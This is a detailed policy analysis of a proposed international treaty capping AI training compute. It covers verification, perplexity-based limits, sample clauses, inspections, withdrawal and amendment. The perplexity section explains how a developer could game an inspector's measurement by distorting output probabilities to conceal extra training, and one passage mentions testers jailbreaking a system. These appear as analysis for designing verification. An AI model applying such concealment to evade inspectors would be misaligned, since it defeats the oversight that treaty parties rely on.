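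An amendment to the Council of Europe's AI convention needs the approval of the Committee of Ministers and then the acceptance of every party, so any one party can block it. This is slower than any procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention or the Montreal Protocol for changing a numerical limit. The convention is therefore a poor choice for drafters who want to add a training cap as a protocol to an existing treaty.

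### Promises that somebody could check

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve Chinese and Western researchers from the nonprofit Safe AI Forum, examines how the two countries could turn a goal for AI into a concrete claim that the other side can check. For example, "AI must remain under human control" is a goal, while "No training run at this site used more than 10²⁴ operations in March" is a claim that an inspector can find false.

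Shih and colleagues discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as three complementary ways to check a claim. In a compute treaty, oversight could mean inspectors who read logs and interview staff. Proof could mean a mathematical certificate that a computation stayed within the rules, which would reveal nothing else about it. Infrastructure could mean meters on the power supply or counters in chips that record how much they compute. Governments would have to trust people for the first, mathematics for the second and equipment for the third. Chinese officials might reasonably refuse to rely on counters inside American-made chips, and American officials might refuse to have Chinese inspectors in their laboratories, so a treaty that used only one method could fail if a government rejected it.

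The paper does not promise that a working system is close. The methods it covers vary in maturity, and it calls for more research and testing before anyone identifies arrangements that both sides could accept. The joint authorship has some value, because Chinese and Western researchers put their names to a common text on verification when their governments had not yet defined what counts as an incident.

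*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), an essay in the law journal Just Security, proposes constraining how developers build and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. An auditor can establish whether a developer ran a required test before release far more easily than whether the model is safe. But a developer can follow every step and still build the system that the rules were meant to prevent, so a treaty intended to stop such a system would also need to limit the resulting system or the computation used to build it.

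### Perplexity as a limit

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested on 30 November that laboratories agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a laboratory show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

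Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one word at a time (strictly, one token at a time) and gives a probability to every possible next word. The tester notes the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. For N words,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a passage begins "The convention entered" and a model gives the next four words, "into force in 1997", probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/16. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely words. If a second model gives "1997" a probability of 1/2 and the other words the same probabilities as before, its perplexity is about 2.4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity that no model may go below without permission.

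Unlike a cap on computation, a perplexity floor does not loosen as algorithms improve, which makes it attractive for a treaty. Developers also track perplexity throughout training, so an on-site inspector could order a halt as soon as a run reached the floor.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would, if limited, lead laboratories to do more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model much better at writing software without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a laboratory that had reached the perplexity floor would have a strong incentive to use its remaining chips for it.

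The measure would be easy to game. Unlike on most tests, a developer would want its model to score poorly. It could add a final step that halves every probability and spreads the remainder over nonsense words, which would exactly double the reported perplexity. Anyone who knew the trick could discard the nonsense words and recover the original model.

A small distortion in a model's measured error can also hide a great deal of training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that a model's prediction error, the logarithm of its perplexity, falls in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the computation cuts the error by only about 11%. By that formula, a developer could conceal a tenfold increase in computation by making its model's error look about 12% larger. If the true perplexity were 8, making it look like 16 would conceal a 300-fold increase.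 These figures are rough because the formula came from models far smaller than today's, but they show how precisely an inspector would have to measure the error.

Inspectors would also need a common unit for comparing models' prediction errors. Perplexity measures error per token, but models divide text into tokens differently. A perplexity of 8 means three bits of error per token, so if one model splits a 1,000-character page into 250 tokens and another splits it into 200, both can score 8 while the first has 750 bits of error and the second has 600. Measuring bits per character solves this. Choosing the test text is harder, because a Chinese model may predict Chinese best and an American model may predict English best. The inspectors would also have to use new writing that neither model had seen in training.

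| | Training computation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| When the developer knows the figure | Before the run | During the run, with a forecast beforehand |
| What an inspector needs | Chip records, running times, power readings | The model itself and unseen text |
| Effect of better algorithms | The limit loosens | The limit holds, if they improve text prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Covered if the treaty counts it | Mostly missed |
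| Use in finding a hidden project | Some, because chips need power and suppliers | None |

A government can let inspectors count chips without showing them its best model, but a perplexity test requires running that model, which is a serious obstacle between rivals. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the model tested was the one the laboratory used. Managed access could help if the test ran on a sealed machine that output only the score.

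Perplexity is also a poor measure of superhuman ability. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people predict the next word worse than even fairly small language models. AI passed the human level on this measure years ago without becoming dangerous, so negotiators would need other evidence to set a perplexity floor, as they would to set a cap on computation.

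Perplexity might work better for revising a computation cap than for replacing it. Inspectors could run an approved training method themselves at a modest scale and measure how much computation it needs to reach a fixed perplexity score. If that amount had halved since the last review, the parties would have a reason to halve the cap. A developer could not distort this test by disguising its own model, but it could still keep its best training method secret.

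## The provisions compared and written out for a compute-based agreement

The sample clauses below use a limit of 10²⁴ operations because the MIRI draft is most detailed at that level. A negotiator who preferred 10²⁶ could use it instead, but would also have to change several other figures. The running times are based on MIRI's assumption that an H100 performs about 989 trillion useful operations per second.

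### Prohibited activity

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans weapons by purpose, while New START and the Montreal Protocol cap quantities. The MIRI draft does both. The EU and US state laws and the 2026 agreements do not forbid any training run because of its size. The rival drafts that set a numerical threshold put it between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations.

> 1. No State Party may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations in total, or let anyone in its jurisdiction do so.
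> 2. The total includes initial and later training, the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, the writing of training data by other models, and trial versions that the developer discards.
> 3. Before any training that takes a model's total above 10²² operations, the developer must report its plan and wait for approval. Nobody may approve a plan that takes the total above 7 × 10²³.
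> 4. Models already above 7 × 10²³ when the treaty takes effect stay legal. People may add up to 10²³ operations to each, counting additions to the model and all copies descended from it together.
> 5. Each State Party must stop any attempt to build an AI system that people could not control, however little computation it uses.

The gap between 7 × 10²³ and 10²⁴ leaves room for a measurement error of 30%.

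Paragraph 2 counts the operations another model spends on writing data, but not the operations used to train that model. Aguirre would count both, which would stop developers from passing an old model's abilities to a new one with little compute. But any model trained on the old model's text would then have to include the old model's total in its own. A lot of text on the web now comes from models above the limit, so almost nobody could train lawfully. The narrower rule gives up some security to keep the treaty workable.

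The main alternative is a cap of 10²⁷, which would stop far fewer companies and be much easier to enforce. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to exceed it, compared with 28 hours for a cap of 10²⁴. But the higher cap would let everyone lawfully train models with up to a thousand times as much computation, which the lower cap is meant to prevent.

Critics of any numerical threshold can object that a model trained with a brilliant method at 5 × 10²³ operations may be more dangerous than one trained with an old method at 10²⁵. The drafters reply that nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, but anyone can count chips. Paragraph 5 covers such a method in principle, though a developer's intent would be hard to prove. The paragraph avoids the word "superintelligence" because the American government now uses it for AI of every kind.

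### Covered entities

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the MIRI draft bind states, which must then bind the people and companies under their jurisdiction. The EU's law applies to whoever puts a model on the market, and the American state laws apply to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. None of them covers a company just because it owns chips or rents them out. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would make cloud providers check who their customers are.

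| Covered entity | Who counts | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| State | Every State Party, with its armed forces and intelligence agencies | Have its law in force before it ratifies; pass all reports to the inspectorate within 24 hours |
| Developer | Anyone who runs, orders or pays for training that takes a model above 10²² operations | Report to its home state 30 days ahead; keep a running total and saved copies of each model |
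| Chip owner | Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents that share a site, a fast network or a job | Register the chips, update the register every 90 days and admit inspectors |
| Cloud provider | Anyone who rents out computation on registered chips | Identify each customer that uses more than 10²¹ operations in a year; report its use every month |
| Chip maker | Makers of AI chips, their memory and the machines that print their circuits | Record every serial number and buyer; sell only to registered buyers in member states |

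Four further rules deal with companies that cross borders or divide their work:

> A company is responsible for any firm it controls, wherever that firm is. It controls a firm if it holds at least a fifth of the votes or supplies at least a fifth of the money or chips. All training on one model counts toward a single total, no matter who does it or where. Two runs count as training the same model if the later run starts from the earlier one's parameters, or if the developer merges their results. Public laboratories and military contractors have the same limits as everyone else, and they may request managed access but not an exemption. No company from a State Party may carry out training above 10²² operations at a site that inspectors cannot enter. A customer from outside the treaty must report to the state that hosts the chips.

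A single rented H100 can perform 10²¹ operations in about 12 days, so a threshold at that level would require cloud providers to identify many ordinary customers. But a customer trying to reach 10²⁴ operations anonymously would need a thousand accounts, compared with ten if the threshold were 10²³.

If the treaty defines control as a stake of at least 20%, it covers five companies that share a laboratory equally. It also makes a pension fund with a 20% stake answerable for training it knows nothing about, so the treaty would need to provide a defence for a fund that had asked the right questions. Requiring a majority stake would be simpler, but it would cover none of the five companies.

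Negotiators could instead cover only companies that spend about $1 billion a year on AI research, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest for domestic law. That would answer the objection that the longer list covers universities and small businesses. But a run of 10²⁴ operations costs only about $560,000, at MIRI's assumed speed and $2 an hour per chip, so a spending test would miss nearly everyone who could break the limit. The test would be much more reasonable with a cap of 10²⁷ operations.

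### Inspections

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention work for an international organisation, while the two parties to New START inspected each other. The Montreal Protocol relies mostly on reported data, and the White House accord relies on auditors who report to the company's own board. An international inspectorate would be normal for an arms treaty. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos found that 63% of the disarmament agreements in a random sample formally involve an intergovernmental organisation in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements.

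Instruments would have to do most of the monitoring, because visits alone would not be enough. A site with 200 H100s could reach the limit in 58 days, so inspectors would have to come about every four weeks to catch a run before it finished. A thousand such sites would need some 12,500 visits a year, more than 60 times the number of industry inspections the OPCW carried out in 2025.

> 1. The inspectorate installs power and network meters at every registered site. It stations inspectors permanently at sites with more than 1,000 H100-equivalents and visits a random tenth of the others each year.
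> 2. Any State Party, or the head of the inspectorate, may demand an inspection of any place in a State Party. No state has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.
> 3. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council members entitled to vote reject it within six hours. The accuser and the accused have no vote.
> 4. From the moment of the demand, the host must preserve all logs and cut the site's outside data connections, except for emergency services. It must admit inspectors within 24 hours.
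> 5. Inspectors may read meters and logs, and may rerun samples of declared work on sealed machines inside the building. They may not copy models, training data or customers' files.
> 6. A refusal is a breach. The site must shut down, and the inspectorate approves no new training in that state until its inspectors get in.

The 24-hour deadline runs from the demand, so a cluster of 10,000 H100s that started an illegal run then could not finish before the deadline. A much larger cluster could, but satellites would probably have found it already. Scher and colleagues suggest that every declared cluster should be within 12 hours' travel of an airport with scheduled international flights, which would make the deadline realistic. An innocent business could still lose a day's trade because of a false accusation, and the treaty should compensate it.

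The MIRI draft's alternative gives the United States and China each a veto, which may be needed to get them to join. The two countries could instead allow each other ten inspections a year without a vote, much as the United States and Russia did under New START.

Governments will object that inspectors are spies. Paragraph 5 limits what inspectors can take away, and the host could reject individual inspectors in advance from a standing list. But an inspector who visits a secret military data centre would still learn where it is and how much power it uses. The drafters can only reply that each government would learn the same about its rival.

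### Duration and withdrawal

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol and the MIRI draft have no end date. New START had one, and *A Narrow Path* proposes a 20-year term. None of the treaties Finke surveyed, which also include the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1972 treaty on missile defences, states the conditions under which its limits end. Their exit clauses mostly deal with a state that wants to leave while the danger remains.

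#### Why states choose end dates

*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) found that most of 234 randomly chosen international agreements from 1925 to 2004 had an end date, including over 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* cites earlier work by Koremenos, which found that about half of security treaties have a limited term, which averages five years.

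Koremenos attributes this to uncertainty. A state that cannot foresee who will gain from an agreement may refuse a permanent commitment but comply with a shorter one. Her example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which gave each exporter a quota. Brazil wanted to lock in its large share, while African producers expected to grow. A fixed term let both sides sign, and they kept cooperating through later agreements, which had cut Brazil's share from 39.2% to 30.8% by 1983. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she adds that end dates become less common as they become more burdensome to use.

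AI fits this pattern well. Neither Washington nor Beijing could know which of them a cap would favour five years later. A fixed term might also save time at the start: *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without one took twice as long to negotiate. (Harder subjects may simply produce both long talks and permanent treaties.)

Koremenos notes in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) that an end date is useful only if the parties learn something before it arrives, and that they learn little when results vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement. Five years without a catastrophe under a compute cap might mean that the cap worked or that the danger was never there. The parties would need to commission research to determine which.

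*Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that existing law and institutions strongly influence the choice of duration. New START, for example, kept the general form of START I's rules on extension and withdrawal. A compute treaty has no direct predecessor, so its drafters would probably borrow from arms control, where the technologies being limited change far more slowly.

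#### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 faced the same argument. The first American draft, in 1965, had no end date. German officials feared that their industry would fall behind, and the Swiss government could hardly conceive of a permanent commitment in such an unpredictable field. Italy's delegate said a permanent treaty would put future generations in "an iron corset" that might burst. Governments were still negotiating the duration clause six years after the talks began, according to *The Continent of International Law*.

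Germany would have preferred the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to last five to ten years. The final text set 25, perhaps because, as Onderco reports, the nuclear age was then barely that old. After 25 years, a conference had to decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. The conference could not choose to let the treaty lapse. New START had no such protection and ended because its parties did not renew it.

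By the conference of 1995 the European allies had dropped their objections, partly because American security guarantees had reassured them. Opposition now came from non-aligned countries, which wanted to keep pressure on the nuclear powers to disarm. One alternative would have required a new vote before each period (a "green light"), another would have renewed the treaty automatically until the parties voted to stop (a "red light"), and a third would have attached conditions. The conference chose indefinite extension. The end date had helped persuade hesitant states to join, but when it was removed, countries without nuclear weapons lost a vote they could have used as leverage. Countries without AI laboratories would have reason to consider that loss before agreeing to extend a compute treaty indefinitely.

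The treaty's exit clause has had a worse record. It allows withdrawal on three months' notice after extraordinary events. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal and claimed it had to give only the one remaining day of notice. Many parties have never accepted this. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Two extra sentences in the treaty could have settled whether a state may suspend its notice and resume it ten years later.

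#### Conditions for lifting a limit

Finke proposes four tests for a relaxation condition. It should be accurate, meaning that it tracks the real danger even when companies with money at stake try to satisfy it on paper. Everyone should be able to verify when it has come about. It should preserve enough sovereignty that governments do not feel trapped, and it should have some precedent. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and rates the options as follows:

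| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Individual exit after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents for some time | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
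| Conditions that a later body will set | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Only progress in safety scores high on accuracy, but it is difficult to write into a treaty. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that had accepted the first result would have raised its limit too soon. Counting incidents is easier, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could stage a few, and a period without incidents under the limit does not show that larger models would be safe.

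Finke therefore recommends postponing the question. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. These would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

This is sensible, but a government that wanted the cap to disappear could stall by rejecting every proposal until the cap expired. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule would prevent that, but it could lead to a permanent cap that nobody had chosen. A compromise is to let the cap continue automatically for a while and then require a vote.

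#### Four months or twelve

Exit clauses are common. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016), Koremenos reports that 70% of the agreements in her sample allow withdrawal, and that only 13 have neither an end date nor any means of exit. The terms vary widely. Huikuri (2023) notes that a member can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time, while no party could leave the Paris Agreement in its first three years. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws.

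An exit clause can encourage states to join, because it insures them against changes they cannot control. A long notice period also protects them from a partner that withdraws suddenly to gain an advantage, as *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, while Finke recommends four months, a period shorter than about 70% of those in a sample of 86 agreements.

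The two figures reflect different concerns. Finke imagines a state outside the treaty that has acquired enough chips to match the leaders and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a party that gave notice at once could be free to respond by the time the outsider was ready. If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Scher and colleagues worry about the party that leaves, because it already has its chips and the others need time to make sure it cannot race ahead.

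Finke's calculation also assumes a cap that only a frontier data centre could reach. If the cap were 10²⁴ operations, an outsider with 10,000 H100s could reach it in about a day, in a building it may already own, and no practical notice period would help. The agreement would have to rely on the chip embargo instead.

> (1) The treaty runs for five years. In the first year the parties set up a panel to draft the conditions for raising the limits. Adopting the conditions requires the votes of three-quarters of the parties, including the United States and China. (2) If the parties have adopted no conditions after five years, the limits continue for two years, and then for two more. After nine years the treaty ends unless a majority, including the United States and China, votes to keep it. (3) A party may leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and it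 must say what those events are. The notice period falls to four months if the inspectorate confirms that a state outside the treaty is preparing a run above the limit. (4) A party that takes back its notice must give the full notice again if it later decides to leave. (5) The limits bind a departing party until its last day, and its registered chips stay open to inspection for three years afterwards.

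Paragraph 5 borrows from the Energy Charter Treaty and is much milder than the MIRI draft, which would require a state to export or disable its large clusters before leaving. A former party could train what it liked, but the other parties would see it happening. If it turned the inspectors away, they would have a clear legal ground for cutting off its chip supply. Scher and colleagues would probably find this too weak, since watching a dangerous training run does not stop it. Their version is safer in theory, but it makes secret cheating more tempting than leaving.

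They would also object to the nine-year term. They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt that it would be enough and think a halt may have to last for decades. But governments may sign for nine years when they would refuse to sign for thirty, and they can renew if the danger remains. The drawback is that developers can plan for the end date, so inspectors would have to watch for stockpiled chips in the last two years.

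### Amendment

Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can change its lists without ratification if none of them objects, and parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten its limits by a vote that also binds those that voted against it. An amendment to the Council of Europe's convention needs every party's consent. In the MIRI draft, one official can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it.

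> 1. Every three months a technical panel measures how much computation the best known methods need to reach a fixed score. The training limits fall in proportion two weeks later, unless the United States and China both object. They stop falling at a tenth of their starting values.
> 2. Nobody may raise a limit except under the conditions the parties have adopted for doing so.
> 3. The head of the inspectorate may cut a limit at once for 30 days, but only once for each new discovery. Affected runs pause until the cut expires or the council decides.
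> 4. A new chip counts at its fastest speed in any number format until the panel rates it.
> 5. A change to the main text binds every party once two-thirds of them, including the United States and China, have ratified it. A party that voted against it may leave on four months' notice.

If the computation needed falls threefold a year, each quarterly cut lowers the cap by about 24%. The cap drops from 10²⁴ operations to 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and reaches the floor of 10²³ after 25 months. Without a floor, it would be 4.1 × 10²¹ after five years. A single H100 can perform that many operations in 48 days, so inspectors would have to look for individual chips. Once the cap reached the floor, the parties would have to restrict research, as MIRI proposes, or accept that models would slowly improve.

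The alternative is to let either power block any cut, as the MIRI draft does, but then the cap would loosen while they argue. A government could object that automatic cuts hand its AI policy to a panel of engineers, but it would have accepted the formula at ratification and could still leave the treaty. Developers would have a reason to hide efficient methods, so the panel would have to rely on the training code that inspectors review.

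### One model and three states

Suppose a company based in state A rents 1,000 H100s in state B from a provider owned in state C. It trains one model in three runs of 4 × 10²³ operations, each lasting about five days. All three states are parties to the treaty.

The company must report each run to A 30 days in advance, because each takes the model's total above 10²² operations. The provider must identify the company and report its monthly use to B, where the chips are, and C must make sure that the provider does so. A and B pass these reports to the inspectorate, which can compare the company's running total with the provider's meter readings.

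The runs count together because each starts from the parameters that the one before it produced. The total goes from 4 × 10²³ operations to 8 × 10²³ and then to 1.2 × 10²⁴. A may approve the first run but must refuse the second, which would take the total past 7 × 10²³. The company could instead do a second run of up to 3 × 10²³ operations.

The safety margin matters if the company carries out all three runs anyway. Suppose it deletes its logs, and inspectors can only estimate the total from the hardware, to within 30%. They could easily prove that the company trained without approval, but not that it broke the ban, because the true figure might be as low as 9.2 × 10²³.

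The company's best defence would be that it had trained three separate models. Inspectors could test this by comparing the parameters at the start of each run with those saved at the end of the previous run. If the models were separate, all three would be legal, even if the company later used them together. Closing this gap would mean limiting how people use finished models.

The MIRI draft has no explicit rule for adding runs together, but its limits lead to a similar result. If the second run counts as further training of an existing model, it exceeds the separate limit of 10²³ operations. If the company says all three were stages of one initial run, the total exceeds the limit of 10²⁴.

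Inspectors may enter the data centre in B, read the code and question staff in A, and examine the provider's billing records in C. Any State Party may demand a challenge inspection, and none of the three accused states may vote on it.

| State | Connection | What it answers for |
|---|---|---|
| A | Home of the company | The breach of the limit, and punishing the company |
| B | Host of the chips | Admitting inspectors and cutting the power when they ask |
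| C | Home of the provider's owner | False or missing customer records |

A carries the main responsibility, since it approves the training and can prosecute the managers. Making B answer for everything would push companies towards hosts with weak inspectors, but if only A were responsible, B could ignore violations in the training it hosts. The MIRI draft requires each party to stop oversized runs by any entity "within its jurisdiction", and here each of the three governments could claim that the entity was in another's jurisdiction. For banned research, Scher and colleagues do foresee a company, a worker and a set of chips in three jurisdictions, and their draft makes each state responsible for its own part. The specimen does the same for training.

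If A halts the training, seals the model and punishes the company, it has met its obligations, and the treaty should say that other parties may not use the company's violation as a reason to drop the cap. If A protects the company, A is also in breach of the treaty.

The answers change when one of the three countries is outside the treaty. If A is outside, the company must report to B, which takes over A's role. If B is outside, inspectors cannot enter the site, so the company and the provider both break their own countries' laws as soon as the first run passes 10²² operations. A and C can prosecute them but cannot switch off the chips. If C is outside, B can still enter the building and cut the power, whoever owns the hardware.
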